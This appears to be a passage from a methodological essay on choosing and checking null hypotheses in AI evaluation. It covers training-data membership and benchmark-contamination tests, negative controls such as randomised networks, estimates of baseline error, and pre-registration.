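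*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes this kind of baseline in its test. It runs the same procedure on a "blind" model with entirely different training data and counts only accuracy above that model's as evidence. This is a good negative control if both models respond in the same way to differences between old and new data, but a weaker blind model might fail to detect a difference that the target model detects.

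Another remedy is to compare texts from just before and just after the date when the developer stopped collecting data. Even texts written a month apart can differ, however. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference deadline that month. Zhang and colleagues add that the method works only for texts published shortly before the cutoff, which are a small part of what most owners want to test. The developer may also have copied the source long before the official cutoff. In that case none of the chosen texts were in the training data, and the test would detect no training even if the model had been trained on thousands of older texts from the same source.

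### Why unpublished drafts don't work either

An author could avoid the problem with dates by comparing a published text with earlier drafts she never shared. Maini and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a form of dataset inference, which tests a whole collection of texts at once. If the published version is like a random pick from the drafts, a model that wasn't trained on it should not systematically assign it a higher probability than the others.

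Final versions are usually more polished than drafts, which could lower their loss for any model. Zhang and colleagues consider the effects of publication a much more serious problem. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then trains a model on a large part of the web but removes every passage of the books. The model will still assign the text a much higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it, because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. The test therefore gives a false positive, even though the name was random and the null hypothesis is true. A fair comparison would require a model trained on the web of a world where everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

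Few texts are as famous as Harry Potter, and the effect may be very small for an obscure blog post. But the texts people fight over in court tend to be ones that others quote and summarise. Someone could also exploit the effect. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant other text on the web that makes a model appear to have trained on his work.

Newer versions of dataset inference still need a suitable comparison set. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025), which works without access to token probabilities, calibrates its test on texts "guaranteed to be unseen". *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) replaces the missing drafts with a language model's imitations of the author's work, and adds a calibration step to correct for differences that generation itself may introduce. This step may not remove the effect of publication, since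 nobody has written reviews of the imitations.

### The published order of a benchmark

For benchmarks, there is a comparison that doesn't need any other texts. A public benchmark is a file with its questions in a certain order. If the order carries no information, a model that never saw the file should have no preference for it, whereas a model that trained on the file may have memorised which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a test. They compute the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffle the questions m times and compute it again for each shuffled file:

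$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled orders that the model finds more probable}}{1 + m}$$

If all orders are equally likely, the published order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p is at most 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. The owner doesn't need to know what loss a model that wasn't trained on the text would have, because the whole reference distribution comes from the model being tested.

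With 100 shuffles, p can't fall below about 0.01. To get smaller values, Oren and colleagues also cut the file into 50 pieces and compare the published order of each piece with the average of its shuffled orders. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This version is approximate and treats the pieces as independent.

"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" tried its test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained for the paper on ten test sets as positive controls. Each set was included between 1 and 100 times. The test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven sets that the model had seen at least ten times, but it detected none of the three that the model had seen once. Detection became reliable at around four copies. A large p-value is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark was absent from the training data.

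The test assumes that the benchmark is exchangeable, meaning that every order of the questions was equally likely when its makers created the file. This assumption fails if the questions are numbered, since any language model will predict that question 8 follows question 7. It also fails if near-duplicates are next to each other, because the first makes the second easier to predict. In both cases, a model that was never trained on the benchmark will assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones, and with enough questions its p-value can become arbitrarily small.

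Oren and colleagues looked for such ordering patterns by hand and used BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers, as a negative control. BioMedLM's p-values were unremarkable for seven of the eight benchmarks they examined. The eighth, MMLU, consists of 57 files, and they set aside 14 because the test flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. At a threshold of 0.05, chance would flag at most six files on average, so some of the 14 probably do have an informative order. But the two control models may not expose every such pattern, because both are weak by current standards. A stronger model might detect that a file runs from easy questions to hard ones.

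The only low p-value on the other seven benchmarks was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on an easy science test. Four models and seven benchmarks make 28 tests, so the Bonferroni correction raises this p-value to about 0.03. Oren and colleagues advise caution with a result this close to the significance threshold and note that they could not count all the tests they ran while developing the method.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, used the same test and reported contamination in every open model it tested except the base version of Gemma. One benchmark, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the tested file kept those questions together, even a model that had never seen the file would assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders. The result for base Gemma is some evidence against this explanation of the positive results, because a pattern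 in the file should have affected that model too.

The test can also miss real exposure because, as *STAMP Your Content* (2025) points out, it detects only a file that the model read in its published order. A developer who shuffled the questions before training would pass. Benchmark makers can at least guarantee the assumption about order by shuffling the questions themselves before release, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

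### An identifier drawn at random

Shuffling before release works because the maker creates the randomness and therefore knows the null exactly. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to any text. Before publishing an article, its owner draws an identifier at random from a large set X and inserts it, for instance as hidden text in the web page. Later she computes the model's loss on every identifier in X and sorts them from lowest to highest. If hers is among the first k, she claims that the model trained on it. When the model has not seen the identifier,

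$$\Pr[\text{rank} \le k] \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

where |X| is the number of identifiers in the set.

To see why, take any one model that had no contact with the identifier. Its ranking of the set may be far from random, for example with 123-456-789 near the top, but in any ranking at most k identifiers can be in the first k places. The owner drew her identifier uniformly and independently of the model, so the chance that she drew one of those k is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every such model that the developer might have trained, so it also holds on average over them. The argument does not require knowing how the model works or what else was in its training data.

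There are a billion nine-digit identifiers. If the owner's ranks among the model's top 1,000, the p-value is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The bound holds for every k at once, so she doesn't need to choose 1,000 in advance and can report the rank she finds. If she tests 50 articles and reports the best result, she must multiply the bound by 50, which gives one in 20,000.

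Ranking a billion strings would be slow, but a random sample is enough. Comparing the identifier with 99,999 randomly chosen others, the formula from the question-order test gives a smallest possible p-value of one in 100,000. An identifier ranked 1,000th of the full billion would get this p-value in about 90% of random samples.

Drawing the identifier at random also solves the problem of a model that happens to have a low loss on one particular text. Such a model may exist, but the owner has only a one-in-a-billion chance of drawing the one identifier on which it has a low loss.

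The bound depends on how the owner drew the identifier. Suppose her system starts every identifier with the year, 2026, and draws only the other five digits. A model that has never seen the article could still assign higher probability to numbers that begin with a recent year, so the correct set has 100,000 members instead of a billion. Rank 1,000 within that set would give a p-value of 0.01. A court would also want evidence that the owner drew the identifier before publication, and didn't search afterwards for one that the model ranked highly.

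The identifier must also have no influence on other texts. Hidden characters that only web crawlers read are unlikely to influence other writers, so they avoid the Harry Potter problem. But if another site published a list of the owner's identifiers, the model could learn one without being trained on the article.

The method can't help with anything already published without an identifier. The bound limits only false accusations, so the method may still fail to detect real training. A model may not memorize a random string that appeared once in its training data, and a developer may delete hidden text before training.

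### Watermarks and planted answers

An owner can also spread the randomness through the text. In one kind of watermark, a random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and software rewrites the text to use green tokens more often. A model trained on enough of this text will also produce slightly more green tokens than expected. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green tokens, where an unmarked text would have about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

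That number again depends on auxiliary assumptions. The key has to be random and unrelated to anything else the model was trained on. The usual formula also treats tokens as independent, but each time the model repeats a green phrase, it adds several green tokens at once. The tester must also keep marked text out of the prompt, or make sure that the model isn't copying from it. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that detection works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. Very few owners supply 5% of a large model's training text, so the method seems more useful for detecting the reuse of a text in a small later stage of training.

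*STAMP Your Content* compares versions of the same benchmark instead. The owner rewords the benchmark several times, watermarking each version with a different key, then publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later, she checks whether the model finds the published version easier to predict. If she chose that version at random, it should not be systematically easier to predict than the others unless the model trained on it. However, people may quote the published wording, and a model that trained on those quotations could find that version easier to predict without having trained on the benchmark itself.

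*DyePack* (2025) describes a method for benchmark makers, who add B backdoors to the test file. Each backdoor teaches a model trained on the file to give one particular answer out of K, drawn at random. In a model that has not seen the file, the number of backdoors that work follows a binomial distribution with B trials and a probability of 1/K. The guesser at the start had the same distribution, but here the makers know that the rate is right, because even a model that prefers some answers can't match random draws more than one time in K on average. With eight backdoors and ten possible answers, a model that has not seen the file would match five or more with a probability of about 0.0004.

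### Text that the model can recite

In several lawsuits, the owners have shown that a model can reproduce long passages of their work. Zhang and colleagues accept this as good evidence and try to put a number on it. Let P be the set of prompts that the owner tries, and U the set of all plausible continuations of those prompts. If the continuations are about equally likely, the chance that an innocent model produces the owner's text is roughly

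$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|P|}{|U|}$$

If each of 50 tokens could plausibly have been either of two words, there would be about 10¹⁵ plausible continuations, and the false positive rate would be around one in a billion even after a million prompts. But nobody can count the plausible continuations, U, and their number depends heavily on how predictable the text is. If there were only 1.1 plausible choices per token on average, as in a standard legal notice, 50 tokens would allow about 117 continuations, and a match found after a few hundred prompts would be worthless as evidence. A prompt can also reveal the continuation, as when it begins a list of numbers or asks the model to repeat a string.

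This method therefore still assumes that the text was one of very many equally plausible ones, an assumption that a random identifier makes unnecessary. The assumption is easy to believe for two or three sentences of original newspaper prose. Zhang and colleagues note that studies that chose long, unpredictable texts and short prompts reported no false positives.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) argues that models can complete even "non-member" texts, which it defines as texts that share no run of n tokens with the training data. Such a model presumably learned the text from shorter or altered fragments. A verbatim completion would still show that some version of the material reached the model, but perhaps not that the developer copied the document in question.

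### Replies and corrected estimates

Since 2024, researchers have mostly looked for ways around the argument instead of disputing it. The closest to a reply is *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026), which defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a text in the training data. In the paper's terms, training many models with and without a text is a randomised trial, whereas comparing old members with new non-members is an observational study, like comparing people who chose to take a drug with people who didn't. Statisticians have methods for correcting such comparisons, and the paper adapts them to language models.

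The corrections need two conditions that may not hold when old texts are compared with new ones. First, after adjusting for the texts' measured features, membership must be as good as random. Second, texts of every kind must have some chance of being a member and some chance of not being one. On WikiMIA, simple word counts identify nearly all the members, so the two groups may have hardly any comparable texts. Even and colleagues also state that the effect can be identified only as an average over many texts, not for an individual text. Their method can therefore estimate how well a membership test works in general, but it can't tell a copyright owner whether a model was trained on her book.

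Other recent methods aim to limit errors across many texts. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose an addition to existing tests that limits the expected share of non-members among the flagged texts. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims at a similar guarantee for what it calls a false identification rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying distribution is usually unknown. Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies where such a guarantee relies on a sample of known non-members, because the sample has to resemble the disputed texts.

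### Exact p-values from the order of training

Developers usually shuffle their training data, which provides another source of known randomness. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses it to test whether one developer built a model from another's. Language models retain recent training examples better than early ones, so if Bob built his model from Alice's, it should give slightly higher probabilities to the texts that hers was trained on late. If Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run, its probabilities can't be systematically related to the order of her training data, because that order was random. This holds for any texts, so texts that are old or easy to predict don't cause false positives.

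The test statistic is the rank correlation between a text's position in Alice's training and its probability under Bob's model. The correlations are only 0.001 to 0.1, but the tests used up to a million short sequences. With a million sequences, the standard error is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Across more than 40 models that others had built from the open Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test also gave evidence that a widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of its data set than its documentation states (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

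Very small p-values give no protection against a wrong null, as discussed in the first section. They are more convincing here because the null is based on a shuffle that the developer carried out and can document. If Alice had trained on simple texts first and difficult ones later, the null would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also describe a version for when Alice has only some text that Bob published. She repeats the last part of her training several times, with the data reshuffled each time, and checks whether Bob's text is more probable under her original model than under the new ones. This version gives only approximate p-values, because exact ones would require many more training runs. On OLMo 2 1B, they used only two other runs for comparison and reported a median p-value of 0.006 for 640 tokens of text. That p-value assumes the spread of scores between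 runs is well known. Accounting for the fact that it was estimated from only two runs, and assuming normally distributed scores, raises the p-value to about 0.15. They do warn that using two runs makes the p-values volatile.

The exact test checks a model's origin, but a newspaper can't use it against a developer who keeps the training order secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order for just part of their data, such as Wikipedia articles.

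### With the missing model in hand

Researchers have now built a comparison that outsiders normally lack, between versions of an open model trained with and without specific documents. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's original training with the same data in the same order, except for some inserted documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair at random. The model the Allen Institute had already released served as the version trained without the inserted documents.

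For documents that appeared once in the new model's training data, training raised the average log-probability per token by 0.022, or about 2% in probability, which was far too little to identify most individual documents. At a false positive rate of 1%, a comparison with the missing model identified only 3.8% of the members. If one candidate document in ten were a member, about 30% of the documents flagged this way would be members. A refined score with separate thresholds for each source identified 31.4% of members, but Banaei and colleagues added that analysis after fixing their protocol. Methods with no comparison model performed close to chance. For papers inserted repeatedly, most members became detectable somewhere between four and eight copies, roughly where the question-order test also starts to work.

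Training is much easier to detect on a group of documents than on a single one. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%. Because coin tosses decided which document of each pair was inserted, the null hypothesis is that either is equally likely to come out ahead. If the inserted document leads in at least 10 of 13 pairs, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of at most 0.046. Detection took 14 pairs when the comparison was a model trained on the same data in another order, and 87 when it was the checkpoint from before this stage of training. These detection results come from a single small model.

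The experiment also measured how much more probable a text becomes when a model is trained on similar texts. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted became more probable by 0.042 per token, apparently because the new model was trained on other arXiv papers. Including a paper in the training data had a smaller effect, 0.023 per token. Anyone who had compared the two models on a single paper would have mistaken the larger effect for proof that the paper was in the training data.

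An owner could copy the paired design by writing similar articles in pairs and flipping a coin to choose which one of each pair to publish. This would give her an exact p-value for testing whether publication affected the model. But if readers had quoted and discussed the published articles, the model might have learned from those quotes and discussions instead, so she would still have to show that it was trained on the originals.

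## How a report can state its null hypothesis and test it

Most benchmark studies have no null hypothesis because they don't test their comparisons statistically. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Readers of the other studies can't tell whether one model's lead is larger than chance would produce. Some of the 16% probably tested against a wrong null hypothesis.

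Official guidance has started to recommend more thorough statistical reporting. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide for people who run benchmarks on language models. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers at Princeton University, quotes several of the draft's practices. The draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing the result for each question as well as the total, and qualify their claims. It also warns that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". A companion publication, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

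The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the US and the UK, published *Best Practice* (2026) in July. The guide still cited the initial draft of AI 800-2, and no final version of AI 800-2 seems to have come out. The guide says baselines should be statistically robust. It also asks evaluators who adjust their protocol as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record would tell readers how many attempts were made, which they have to guess in most reports.

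An evaluator could follow all this advice and still not say what score she would expect from a model without the ability. She can estimate that score in several ways, each with its limits.

### Running the analysis where there is nothing to find

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. Their report, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, compared the scanner's signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels (small cubes of tissue). The difference passed a threshold of p < 0.001 in 16 voxels, some of them in the salmon's brain. Chance alone should produce about eight (8,064 × 0.001), and neighbouring voxels share noise, so 16 is not very surprising. None of the 16 remained significant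 after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The dead salmon was a negative control for the whole analysis. A dead fish can't respond to photographs, so if an analysis keeps finding effects in dead fish, one of its auxiliary assumptions must be wrong.

Estimating a false positive rate takes many tests on data with no real effect. In *Cluster Failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson took brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, repeating this about three million times with different designs and settings. At a 5% threshold, about 5% of the analyses should have found an effect. But in tests for clusters of neighbouring voxels, common software packages found an effect in up to 70% of analyses.

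The main cause was an incorrect assumption in the software: the similarity between voxels fades with distance more slowly in real scans than the software allowed for. Simulated noise generated from the same assumption wouldn't have revealed the error. A check on null data is useful only if the data have the awkward features of real data, so a computer's random guesses are a poor control for a multiple-choice test whose options contain clues.

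An AI evaluator can test the null hypothesis by repeating the full procedure, including the choice of prompt and the scoring, on systems that can't have the ability being tested, and counting how often it reports an effect. Agent benchmarks already have one such system, an agent that does nothing.

A hundred control runs are enough to catch an error as large as the one in the brain-imaging software, but they can easily miss a smaller one. Suppose an evaluator does 100 control runs at the 5% level and decides that her procedure is faulty if it reports an effect in 10 or more. A sound procedure will fail this check about 3% of the time, but one with a true false positive rate of 10% will pass about 45% of the time.

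### Randomised networks

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can create a control like the dead salmon by running their analysis on a network that has the same architecture as the one they are studying, but random weights.

An early use of this control involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which many methods produced nearly identical maps after the researchers reset all the network's parameters. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using the network. The maps looked convincing partly because people also notice edges. Leavitt and Morcos complain that interpretability studies often lack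 a concrete null hypothesis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the control into a formal test. The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and then repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks with } T \text{ at least as large}}{B + 1}$$

The null hypothesis is that the trained network is drawn from the same distribution as the randomised networks. The p-value formula is the same as in the question-order test, with randomised networks in place of shuffled files. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100.

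The paper tries the test on probes, simple models that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict whether a film review is positive, researchers often conclude that the network represents sentiment. Each experiment used 100 randomised networks.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
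|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | every layer far above random guessing | no layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | above always guessing the commonest one | only the middle layers above |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | far above random guessing, even before the first layer | final layers clearly above |

The first row doesn't show that BERT, an older language model from Google, learned nothing about sentiment. Words like "awful" are in the input, and some trace of them survives random layers, so a probe can pick it up. Comparing the probe with random guessing therefore mixes what the network computed with what was already in the text. For places, the researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them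 through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above that baseline.

Testing all 12 of BERT's layers also requires a stricter threshold. A Bonferroni correction lowers it to about 0.0042, and reaching a p-value that small would take at least 239 randomised networks, not 100. An alternative that needs fewer networks is to compare the best layer's score from each network, trained or randomised, so that the null distribution accounts for choosing the best layer.

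The paper lists other ways to randomise, such as shuffling the labels, resetting one block of layers or rotating the activations. They are useful for different questions, and some suit a given method badly. For example, an ordinary linear probe can fit rotated activations exactly as well as the originals. With rotation as the null, every null result would equal the observed one and p would be 1, whatever the network had learned. Rotation makes sense for claims about individual neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

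Even with a well-chosen null of this kind, the test is what the paper calls "a low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so beating the random one shows only that training made some relevant difference. Several incompatible explanations may pass the test. If either of two pathways in a network is enough to produce the behaviour, an account of only one could easily beat every randomised network and still be incomplete.

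### Comparing a system with itself

To test the claim that a new model beats an old one, an evaluator can use a comparison of the old model with itself as the control. She tests the old model twice, as if the two runs were different models, and measures how large a lead one run gets over the other. A random network is no use as a control for this claim, since both models would beat it.

The Princeton researchers ran 14 leading models on agent benchmarks, with five attempts at each task, and found that the same agent often gets different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. They point out that agents with the same 70% success rate can behave very differently. An agent that always passes the same 70 of 100 tasks scores 70 every time. For an agent with a 70% chance of passing each task, the score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the difference between two runs has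 a standard deviation of 6.5. If another agent beat this one's last score by five points, that would be weak evidence that it was better.

Repeated runs under identical conditions don't show how much results change when the conditions do. The Princeton letter also reports that agents can fail when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 49.4% and 75.4% on the same 500 problems, depending on the prompt. Companies that host an open model may also compress it or choose different default settings, so two evaluators who name the same model may have tested slightly different systems.

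Suppose each of two models goes through a different but reasonable setup. Let s be the standard error of one score from sampling, and τ the standard deviation of a model's true score across such setups. If the models are equally good on average, their difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2\,(s^2 + \tau^2)}$$

In the earlier example of two models on 200 fixed questions, s was about 1.0 point, and a four-point lead had a p-value of 0.006. If τ is 2.5 points, the standard deviation of the difference rises from 1.4 to 3.8 points and the p-value rises to about 0.30, so the lead could easily come from the setups.

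This null allows for too much variation if both models went through the same setup, because a helpful prompt then helps both and much of its effect cancels. The evaluator should run both models in several setups and measure how much the gap between their scores varies. Comparing a model with itself also can't detect errors that affect both runs equally, such as a wrong answer key or a leaked test, because the two runs will still agree closely.

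### Estimating the null from many results

An evaluator who runs hundreds of similar tests can sometimes estimate the null distribution from the results. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed this in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004) for studies that test thousands of genes at once. Most genes are unrelated to the disease being studied, so most of the results show what happens when there is no effect.

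Suppose she tests 1,000 different demographic edits to prompts and expresses each result as a z-value, the number of standard errors from zero. If her assumptions are right, the z-values of edits with no effect follow a standard normal curve, and half of them lie between −0.67 and +0.67. She finds instead that the middle half of her results runs from −0.94 to +0.94. An estimate of the true spread is

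$$\hat\sigma_0 = \frac{Q_3 - Q_1}{1.35} = \frac{0.94 + 0.94}{1.35} \approx 1.4$$

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles. Her standard errors were apparently too small, perhaps because she treated related prompts as independent. A result with z = 3.5 has a two-sided p-value of 0.0005 under the original null. Dividing by 1.4 gives z = 2.5 and a p-value of 0.012. Among 1,000 edits with no effect, the corrected null predicts about 12 results that large, whereas the original one predicts about 0.5.

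But the quartiles depend on all the results, including the real effects, so Efron's method needs around 90% or more of the nulls to be true. If the standard errors are correct and 10% of the edits have real effects that add a spread of 3 to their z-values, the null's estimated spread is 1.08 instead of 1, which does little harm. With 37% real effects, the estimate is 1.4. The evaluator would then see the same quartiles as before and discount her results, even though the original null was right.

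The method can also estimate the centre of the null, but this is riskier in a bias audit. If a model treats women slightly worse in every scenario, the centre of the results shifts, and an evaluator who uses that centre as her null will subtract the bias she is looking for. Jo and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated question difficulty from models with shared flaws. The evaluator should therefore estimate the centre from edits with no demographic content.

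### How wrong the baseline would have to be

With a single score, such as 34 out of 100, there is no collection of results to learn from. The evaluator can still calculate how wrong each assumption would have to be before the p-value reached 0.05. For the guessing rate, she looks for the value g that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=34}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,g^{k}(1-g)^{100-k} = 0.05$$

which is about 26.1%. This break-even baseline is also the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy, so many statistics packages will compute it. She can do similar calculations for the other assumptions.

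| Assumption | Value in the null | Value at which p reaches 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing rate | 25% | 26.1% |
| Design effect | 1 | about 1.4 |
| Independent attempts | 1 | fewer than 2 |

With five questions on each passage, a correlation of only about 0.1 within passages gives a design effect of 1.4. Small errors can also combine to push the p-value above 0.05. It stays just below 0.05 with either a guessing rate of 26% or a design effect of 1.2 alone, but rises to about 0.06 with both.

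Given the table, the evaluator only needs to show that the guessing rate is below 26.1%, not that it is exactly 25%. Even if a model that sees only the options scores 25%, she would still need roughly 4,000 answers, or 40 per question, to rule out 26.1% with 95% confidence. Since real models often score much higher than 26.1% from the options alone, she should expect the claim to fail. For a score of 60, the break-even baseline is about twice as high, so a short blind test would be enough.

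The calculation doesn't show how likely the break-even value is. It also works only for assumptions that can be expressed as a number. Leakage of questions has no natural numerical scale, although she could calculate how many leaked answers would account for the excess.

### A model paragraph

A report can fit most of this into one paragraph. The example below is about the score of 34, and its checks and results are invented.

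> The model answered 34 of 100 four-option questions correctly (95% interval: 25% to 44%). The null hypothesis is that it makes no use of the questions and has an independent 25% chance of answering each one correctly. If so, the probability of 34 or more correct answers (the p-value) is 0.028. The team shuffled the options so that their position gives no clue. To check the guessing rate, the team showed the same model only the options, 20 times for each question in new random orders. It chose correctly 28% of the time, and a 28% guessing rate raises the p-value to 0.11. Ninety of the questions stand alone, and the other ten form five pairs about the same case. If the answers in each pair were always both right or both wrong, the p-value would be 0.034 with a guessing rate of 25% and 0.12 with 28%. The team wrote the questions after the developer had released the model, chose the prompt on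 50 separate practice questions, and ran the test once. Two people read all 100 answers and agreed with the scoring program. The result is not significant at the 0.05 level if the guessing rate is above 26.1%, and the options-only test suggests that it is. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the questions. It is also weak evidence that the model cannot answer them, because a model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 34 or lower about 13% of the time.

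The paragraph states its null hypothesis precisely. The blind test suits the null "makes no use of the questions" but not "knows no chemistry", which is a different claim. The paragraph also gives the unfavourable p-values next to the favourable one, so a reader who disagrees with the team about the pairs can find the p-value that fits her view.

The blind test's 28% is an estimate from 2,000 answers, with a standard error of about one percentage point. A guessing rate two standard errors lower (26%) gives a p-value of 0.047, and one two standard errors higher (30%) gives 0.22, so the team would be wrong to present 0.11 as the true p-value.

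### Every check has assumptions too

A sceptic might object that each check on a null hypothesis relies on another null, which also needs checking, so the evaluator never finishes. Hiding the question, for instance, may do more than remove information. Without a question, a model may behave oddly, such as by always picking the first option, and its blind score would then be a poor guide to how it guesses on the real test. Similarly, paraphrases can change a prompt's meaning, and people at rest are still thinking.

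The sceptic is right that a test cannot prove its own null hypothesis's assumptions, but some assumptions are less doubtful than others. The evaluator can make some of them true. If she shuffles the options herself, their order is random, and the k/|X| bound for a secret identifier holds because the owner drew the identifier at random. For the other assumptions, she can use several nulls that would fail for different reasons. If the model in the example had scored 60, the p-value would be below one in a billion even with a guessing rate of 28% and perfectly linked pairs, so the remaining doubts would be about leaks and scoring.

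### Choosing the null after seeing the score

A more practical worry is that evaluators can exploit the new choice of nulls. The p-values in the model paragraph run from 0.028 to 0.12, and both of those figures are calculated correctly. A company can report 0.028 to advertise a new ability or 0.12 to reassure a regulator.

A stricter significance threshold solves only part of the problem. Dhar and colleagues cite an argument that the usual thresholds are too permissive when researchers have many choices in how they evaluate. Requiring p < 0.005 would make it harder to reach significance by trying a few analyses, but it does little about a wrong baseline on a large test, where a model that only guesses can get a p-value far below 0.005.

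Psychologists responded to a similar problem with pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. An evaluator could register the claim, the test statistic, the null and the control runs, along with a rule for what happens if a control fails, such as "if the blind score is above 25%, the blind score becomes the baseline". The final null then depends on the controls but not on the score being tested, so nobody can choose it to suit the result.

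Pre-registration prevents selection, but it doesn't fix a bad null hypothesis. Bennett's uncorrected analysis would have found the same 16 voxels even if he had registered it beforehand. Outsiders also can't easily verify that registration came before the results, because a benchmark run may take only minutes and leave no public trace. And some problems become apparent only in the data. An evaluator who notices a broken answer key afterwards should fix it, report the results with both versions, and say which one she had planned to use. Banaei and colleagues similarly separated their later analysis from their fixed protocol.

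A further difficulty in safety testing is that testers often have to improve their prompts as they go. The Network's guide calls this capability elicitation and warns that without it, an evaluation may miss abilities that a model has but doesn't show under default settings. Fixing a single prompt in advance would make the p-value easy to interpret, but the evaluation would be much less useful. The evaluator can instead register the search, for example by planning to try up to 50 prompts on one set of questions and then run the best prompt once on a fresh set.

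### Nulls that hide a hazard

Most corrections in this area raise the baseline, which makes real abilities harder to detect. This may be welcome when evaluating a company's marketing claims but could be a serious problem in a test of dangerous knowledge.

Suppose a model knows the answers to ten of the 100 questions and guesses the rest at 25%. With a baseline of 25%, the evaluator reports an effect if the score is at least 33, which happens about half the time. If she adopts a baseline of 30% to be cautious, the score has to be at least 39, and her chance of detecting the ability falls to about 8%. A baseline from the blind test can reduce that chance further, because any chemistry the model uses to choose among the options then counts as guessing.

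An evaluator can reverse the burden of proof. She decides with experts what accuracy would be worrying, say 40%, and takes as her null hypothesis that the model is at least that accurate. Suppose the model answers 34 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 34 or lower with probability 0.13, so she can't reject the null or call the model safe on this evidence. If she used the blind baseline of 28% as her null instead, she couldn't claim that the model had the ability either, because 100 questions are too few to distinguish 28% from 40% reliably.

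An interval shows this more directly than two tests do. The model scored 34% with the questions and 28% without them. The difference is 6 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 15 if the two scores are treated as independent, so the questions may have helped the model a good deal or not at all. Readers can apply their own idea of what would be dangerous, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single null for everyone.

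But intervals come from the same kind of statistical model as p-values and depend on its assumptions. The interval of 25% to 44% for the model's accuracy accounts only for chance variation on 100 independent questions. If the scoring program had marked 12 correct answers wrong because of their format, the real score would be 46%, above the top of the interval.
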